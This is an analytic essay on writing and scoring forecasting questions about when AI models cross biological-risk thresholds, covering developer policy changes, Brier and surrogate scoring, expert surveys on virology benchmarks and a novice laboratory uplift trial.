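Changes in a developer's framework are especially likely to affect long-running questions. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers CBRN level 4 and stays open until 2036. It opened on 25 June 2025, and in November three forecasters put the date at October 2027. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight months after the question opened, and the current version has CB-2 in place of CBRN-4. An announcement about CB-2 might or might not resolve the question.

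A question tied to one version of a policy can still be hard to settle. The creator of the Manifold market on ASL-3 had specified version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety levels, which kept the definition fixed. But Anthropic had stopped assessing its models against that version, so the creator had to judge whether the newer thresholds were close enough to the old ones.

Question writers can plan for some of these changes. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a market based on AI Digest's survey for 2026, concerns a set of test questions that OpenAI might revise. Under its rules, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the set, and the question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026.

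With a similar rule, the CBRN question would have moved to OpenAI's new category for biology and chemistry in April 2025, and the organisers would have had no reason to void it in May. But they would still have had to decide in July whether a model counts as High when OpenAI treats it as High without claiming that it has the ability. A rule for that case has to name the event that resolves the question as yes, such as OpenAI applying its High safeguards to a model, whatever OpenAI says about the evidence.

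## Whether forecasts of crossing can be scored

Once a question names the event that resolves it, its organisers can score the forecasts, which means measuring how close each came to the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

S(p, y) = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the question resolves as yes and 0.09 if it resolves as no. If the question is void, the forecast gets no score.

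### What a scoring rule needs

The Brier score is useful because forecasters can't expect to improve it by misstating their beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting their true beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. They credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

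Suppose someone believes that the probability of yes is b but reports p. Their expected Brier score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals b, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many plausible scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the probability was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero.

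This guarantee applies only to the event the organisers record as the outcome. Question writers therefore check whether the event is clear enough to record. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide to writing research questions, recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could definitively answer the question. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as decline.

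"Will a model cross the biological threshold by the end of next year?" fails too. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether crossing means ability, demonstration or designation, and if it means ability, how much help counts as "significant". A question writer could fix both problems by asking whether a model released by then would at least double the share of novices who succeed at a specified task. The clairvoyant could answer that, but anyone else would need results from a suitable trial. A scorable question therefore needs a clear meaning and an answer that people can find out.

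Unclear wording can make a forecast hard to score even when the facts are easy to check. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a product made of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" meant or what counted as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to decide, even though anyone could have visited the restaurants. With a biological capability, people may disagree about the wording and also be unable to observe the facts.

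### When nobody observes the outcome

If nobody ever learns whether a model had the ability, a 30% forecast has a Brier score of either 0.09 or 0.49, and nobody can tell which. Only a 50% forecast has a known Brier score, because it gets 0.25 either way. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead, on which the 30% forecast would get 0.36 or 1.20.

These bounds usually can't show which of two forecasters did better. Suppose two people forecast ability at 30% and 76%, the figures that one person could have given in the 2024 survey under the demonstration and exclusion standards respectively. The 30% forecast scores better if the answer is no (0.09 against 0.58), and the 76% forecast scores better if the answer is yes (0.06 against 0.49). A judge should expect the lower forecast to score better whenever they put the probability of yes below 53%, the midpoint of the two, so the winner would depend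 on the judge's own opinion of the model.

One disputed resolution can also change a forecaster's average score substantially. In that survey, the median forecasts on cybersecurity and model autonomy were 60% and 65%, and both questions resolved as yes. Someone who gave the median answers would have an average Brier score of 0.14 on those two questions. If the CBRN question, with its 30% forecast, is counted as a yes, the average rises to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If it is counted as a no, the average falls to 0.12.

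Voiding every unclear case changes which forecast gets the best score. In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 have the ability. Tests demonstrate it in 10 models, exclude it in 32 and leave the question open for 58. If the organisers void the 58, 10 of the remaining 42 questions resolve as yes. Someone who believes that a model has a 20% chance of having the ability should therefore report 24%. The same person should report 12% if the tests could exclude the ability in nine out of ten models that lack it, and 56% if they could exclude it in only one out of ten.

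Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organisers will probably never check the answer, because multiplying all scores by the same constant doesn't change which report is best. In the example, though, the chance of getting an answer depends on the answer, because the tests settle the question for half of the models that have the ability and 40% of those that lack it.

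### Forecasts of designation

A designation is a dated public decision, so forecasts of it can be scored if the question specifies whether precautionary designations count. Suppose that in June 2025 someone gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would apply its High biological safeguards by the end of the year, whatever it said about the evidence. OpenAI did apply them, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49. A 30% forecast of a different event, that OpenAI would report definitive evidence of the ability by then, gets 0.09 because OpenAI did not report it.

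With separate questions, OpenAI would have earned credit for predicting its own conduct and the state of the evidence, but not for predicting what its models could do. Of the three invented forecasts it could have made that month, the 90% forecast that the company would apply the safeguards scores 0.01. The 5% forecast that a trial would show the ability scores 0.0025, since no published trial had done so by the end of the year. The 30% forecast of the ability itself gets no score.

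A company may decide on a designation weeks before announcing it, apply it to a model it never releases, or withdraw it later. The question writer should therefore specify whether the date of the decision or the announcement counts, whether unreleased models count, and whether a later withdrawal changes the answer.

Even a clear forecasting question can fail to measure what its writer cared about. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among common failures of technical forecasting questions. For example, if a developer began routinely applying safeguards to every new model, a question about safeguards would resolve as yes even if what models can do had not changed.

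### Forecasts of ability

A designation made under the exclusion standard can't settle a forecast of ability. In the example, 48 of the 68 designated models lack the ability.

Organisers who scored forecasts against the designation would reward the wrong ones. The table compares a forecaster who correctly gives each model a 20% chance of having the ability with one who gives 68%.

| Forecast of ability | Average score if organisers could observe the ability | Average score if organisers use the designation |
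|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 68% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The forecaster who better judges what the models can do gets the worse score. People who noticed this would stop reporting what they thought about the models and instead report how likely the company was to declare the threshold crossed, while still presenting their answers as forecasts of ability.

A designation is still evidence of ability, since it raises the probability from 20% to 29% in the example. Organisers could therefore resolve the question at 29% and give each forecaster the average of the yes and no scores, weighted by that probability. For a 30% forecast, the score would be 0.29 × 0.49 + 0.71 × 0.09, or about 0.21.

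The 29% depends on the organisers' starting probability of 20%, which is the quantity the forecasters are trying to estimate, so the scoring would mostly reward forecasters who agreed with the organisers. If the organisers had started at 50%, they would put the probability at 62.5% after the same designation, and the same forecast would score 0.34.

Clearances are more useful. If the developer never clears a model that has the ability, organisers can resolve the question as no for every model it clears. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so on that assumption a 30% forecast that Sonnet 4 had the CBRN-3 ability scores 0.09. But if organisers scored only the cleared models, every scored question would resolve as no, and the best strategy would be to always forecast zero.

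### Correcting for designations that are wrong

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) gives a method for scoring forecasts against an unreliable record of the outcome when the record's error rates are known. The method adjusts the score so that, on average, forecasters get what they would have got against the true outcome.

Two error rates are needed. Let m be the share of models with the ability that the developer fails to designate, and let e, as before, be the share of models without the ability that it designates. The adjusted scores are

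- after a designation: [(1 − e) × S(p, 1) − m × S(p, 0)] / (1 − m − e)
- after a clearance: [(1 − m) × S(p, 0) − e × S(p, 1)] / (1 − m − e).

If the developer misses no crossings and designates 60% of the models that lack the ability, then m is 0 and e is 0.6. The score after a designation becomes S(p, 1), the ordinary score for a yes. The score after a clearance becomes

[S(p, 0) − 0.6 × S(p, 1)] / 0.4.

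For a 30% forecast, the adjusted score is 0.49 after a designation and (0.09 − 0.294) / 0.4 = −0.51 after a clearance. The negative score is better than a perfect ordinary score. It offsets the times when the developer designated a model that lacked the ability and the forecast was scored as if the answer were yes. For a model without the ability, the average is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × (−0.51) = 0.09, which is the score the forecast should get when the answer is no.

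The correction also puts the two forecasters in the right order.

| Forecast of ability | Adjusted score after a designation | Adjusted score after a clearance | Average over the 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | −0.86 | 0.16 |
| 68% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

These averages match those that organisers would get by observing the ability. So the objection that designations are evidence is right in principle, and an organiser who knew the error rates and had enough cases could use designations to score forecasts of ability.

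Nobody knows the error rates for biological thresholds. Measuring e would require finding out which of the designated models lacked the ability, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need the correction. A wrong guess can reward very inaccurate forecasts. Suppose e is really 0.6 but the organisers assume 0.5. A forecaster who believes that a model has a 20% chance of having the ability would get the best expected score by reporting 36%. If the organisers assume 0.8, the same forecaster should report zero. The rate also probably differs between developers and rises as models pass the easier tests. The other error rate may not be zero, since developers can clear a model that has the ability if their tests fail to draw it out.

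Replication Markets, a project in which people predicted whether published studies would hold up when repeated, had a milder version of this problem. Researchers could repeat only a small fraction of the studies, so for the rest the project tried surrogate scoring, which scores forecasts against a proxy for the outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) says the remaining challenge is to find a proxy with known error rates.

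Liu and Chen propose estimating the error rates from the forecasters' own answers. They measure how often one forecaster says yes, how often two say yes about the same event, and how often three do. These three frequencies are enough to calculate the error rates if the forecasters' mistakes are independent and the organisers know whether yes or no is the more common true answer. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) likewise describes estimating the rates by pooling information across events.

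Forecasters of biological capability read the same few system cards, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. They would agree perfectly if they were all right or if they all copied the developer's designation, and their agreement alone doesn't show which is the case.

There are also too few designations to score forecasts this way. Adjusted scores vary much more than ordinary ones, because each clearance has to offset several mistaken designations. In the example, distinguishing the 30% forecaster from the 76% forecaster by two standard errors would take about six models if organisers could observe the ability. With adjusted scores it would take about 50, even if the organisers knew the error rates exactly and the models were unrelated. Developers have made far fewer biological designations than that, and often based one on the last. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency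 Test* puts the number of different questions needed to identify consistently good forecasters at around 100, even when the answers are observed.

### Forecasting a named test result

Forecasters can instead predict something observable that is related to the ability. The best example for biology is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters.

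The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then did the same for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a particular capability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any such assumption, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Participants also predicted when models would reach each capability.

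Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on its study. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how teams of virologists did on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

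The result was clear because the researchers had named the test and the human standard, so nobody had to interpret a company's statement about what it could not rule out. Someone who had given a 5% chance that a model would match the best team by the end of April 2025 would have a Brier score of 0.90.

Organisers can also score a forecaster's probabilities for a whole set of dates. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. In a simplified example, a forecaster gives a result a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 35% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. If it happens in 2025, the scores for the four deadlines are 0.81, 0.64, 0.42 and 0.16, which total 2.03. Under this method, a forecaster who is wrong by one year gets partial credit compared with one who is wrong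 by ten.

The design also made participants commit in advance to what a test result would mean. They had recorded that a model matching the best team would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, so they could not easily dismiss the test once a model had passed it. But the increase isn't necessarily an estimate of how much harm that skill would cause. A participant might raise the estimate because a model passing so early would be a sign of fast progress in general.

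The epidemic estimates themselves are almost impossible to score. If there is no such epidemic in 2028, a 0.3% forecast scores 0.000009 and a 1.5% forecast scores 0.000225. At a constant risk of 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would occur on average about once in 67 years, and at 0.3% about once in 333 years, so even decades of outcomes might not show which estimate was closer.

The sample limits what the study can show about experts in general. The institute recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium, people from biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. The think tank and workshop recruits may take the risk more seriously than other biologists do. However, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the superforecasters gave similar estimates of the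 risk.

#### A test score is not the ability

Passing the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't show that a model could help a novice obtain and use a weapon. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise. But the model answered questions that experts had already written down, whereas a novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice. Anthropic similarly says, in an article on its own testing, that judging the risk takes more than knowing how well a model does on a quiz.

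Organisers could get closer to measuring the ability by testing people who use a model. Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift* reports a study in which novices worked on computer-based biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models did better on nearly all the tasks and beat experts on several. A forecast about such a study would concern uplift, but the tasks involved no laboratory work.

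Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only biological evaluations whose results outsiders can easily compare numerically across developers and over time. But benchmarks also leave out much of the real task, so a forecast question writer often has to choose between an outcome that is easy to score and one that closely reflects the ability.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Before the results of the trial with 153 novices were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in a survey how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks, which is a question closer to the ability itself. The table gives the median forecasts.

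| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts for the whole sample implied that models would more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the groups were too small for the Forecasting Research Institute to draw firm conclusions about the difference.

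The two surveys found that forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. An organiser who had used the test result to score forecasts of practical help would have rewarded people for overestimating that help. The laboratory trial is also an incomplete measure of the ability, but it shows that a forecaster's record on one proxy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

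The share of participants who complete a task is also a better basis for scoring a forecast than the "true" uplift, because anyone can read the share from the published results. The true uplift would remain uncertain even after the trial, because only nine people completed the core tasks.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of the others did, and the median was 0.7%. They expected 7% of the people with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If someone repeats the trial, organisers could score those forecasts within months.

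The 15 people who scored best on questions about the trial did not have very different views of the risk from the group as a whole. Their median risk estimate in the first survey was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Organisers can use a trial to find out who predicts trials well, but it would be a guess to assume that the same people are right about epidemics.

### Asking a panel later

Organisers could appoint a panel of experts to judge, several years later, whether a model had the ability by a given date. Forecasters would then predict the panel's verdict, which people can observe. By 2030 the panel might have results from larger trials, and if the developer had kept the old model, the panel could test it with better methods than existed when it came out. This would reduce the worry that testers in 2027 had missed something the model could already do.

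The panel could give a probability instead of a verdict. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* describes proxy scoring, in which organisers apply an ordinary scoring rule but replace the true outcome with an estimate between 0 and 1. If the panel put the probability at 60%, a 30% forecast would score (0.3 − 0.6)², or 0.09. Forecasters then have a reason to be honest about the ability if they expect the panel's probabilities to be right on average.

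A panel that relied heavily on the developer's original designation would have the same problem as before and would take longer to reach a result. The question writer should therefore decide in advance who appoints the panel, what unpublished results it may see, and how it should treat missing evidence. Without a rule on missing evidence, some members might treat an untested ability as present and others as absent, so the outcome would depend on who was on the panel.

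### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome to score a forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict that team's answer is to do the same.

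The researchers tested a version of the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for later that month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The Brier group could win money for having the best Brier scores, the reciprocal group for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

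Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers that nobody can check, thinks this experiment tested something easier than the method's main idea. The participants predicted the answers of a panel they had reason to think was better informed than they were, whereas in full reciprocal scoring they would predict the answers of people like themselves. He finds the evidence for such methods sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He describes an experiment on a related method in which participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better than honest ones.

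One weakness Karger and colleagues acknowledge is that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. They suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But the weakness matters particularly for biological thresholds, because much of the best evidence about a model's biological abilities is confidential. A specialist who tested the model for its developer may know that the other team, however large, can't learn the results, and would then score better by predicting what people who don't know the results believe.

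Forecasters can also agree and be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, experts and superforecasters made the same mistake about how soon models would match the best virologists. Under reciprocal scoring, each group could still have earned excellent scores for predicting the other's forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring is better at making people think carefully about an unanswerable question than at establishing who was right. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes using it to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. A survey on biological capability could use both kinds of score by asking the same people about test results, which organisers can check, and about the capability itself, where organisers can only compare forecasters with one another.

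### Choosing what to ask

The most useful scorable question is the one whose answer would give the most information about the ability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a way to choose such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. The researchers then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction.

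The same idea works for the 100 invented models. One simple measure is the average squared change that an answer makes to someone's probability that a model has the ability. For "Did tests demonstrate the ability?", a yes raises the probability from 20% to 100% and a no lowers it to 11%, for an average of 0.071. For "Did the developer designate the model under the exclusion standard?", a yes raises it to 29% and a no lowers it to zero, for an average of 0.019. By this measure, the question about demonstration is almost four times as informative.

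A better question still is whether tests demonstrated the ability, excluded it or left it open, which gives 0.077. Unlike a designation, this question separates a proven ability from an unresolved doubt, and forecasters can give a probability for each of the three answers.

The table applies this to forecasts about future models. The numbers and dates in the wordings are examples.

| Wording | What the answer would settle | What would remain open |
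|---|---|---|
| "Will a model cross the CB-2 threshold by the end of 2027?" | Nothing, until someone chooses what "cross" means | Which event the forecasters were predicting |
| "Will Anthropic announce by then that it is treating a model as having CB-2 capabilities, including as a precaution?" | Whether the company designates a model | Whether the model has the ability |
| "Will Anthropic state by then that it judges a model to have CB-2 capabilities? Precautionary statements do not count." | Whether the company reaches a positive finding | Whether the finding is correct |
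| "Will a model score at least 60% on the current version of the Virology Capabilities Test by then?" | Whether models reach that score | Whether the skill helps anyone in practice |
| "In the next published laboratory trial with at least 150 novices, what share of the people with models will complete all the core tasks?" | How many people succeed under the trial's conditions | What people could do with more time, other methods or a newer model |
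| "Will the 95% interval for uplift in that trial lie above 2, lie below 2 or contain 2?" | Whether the trial demonstrates a twofold uplift, excludes it or leaves it open | Whether the same uplift applies to the whole process of making a weapon |
| "In 2030, will most members of a named panel put the probability above 80% that a model released by the end of 2027 had the ability?" | What informed experts conclude with later evidence | Whether the experts are right |
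| "What median probability will a second team of forecasters give that such a model had the ability?" | What other forecasters believe | Whether their shared belief is true |
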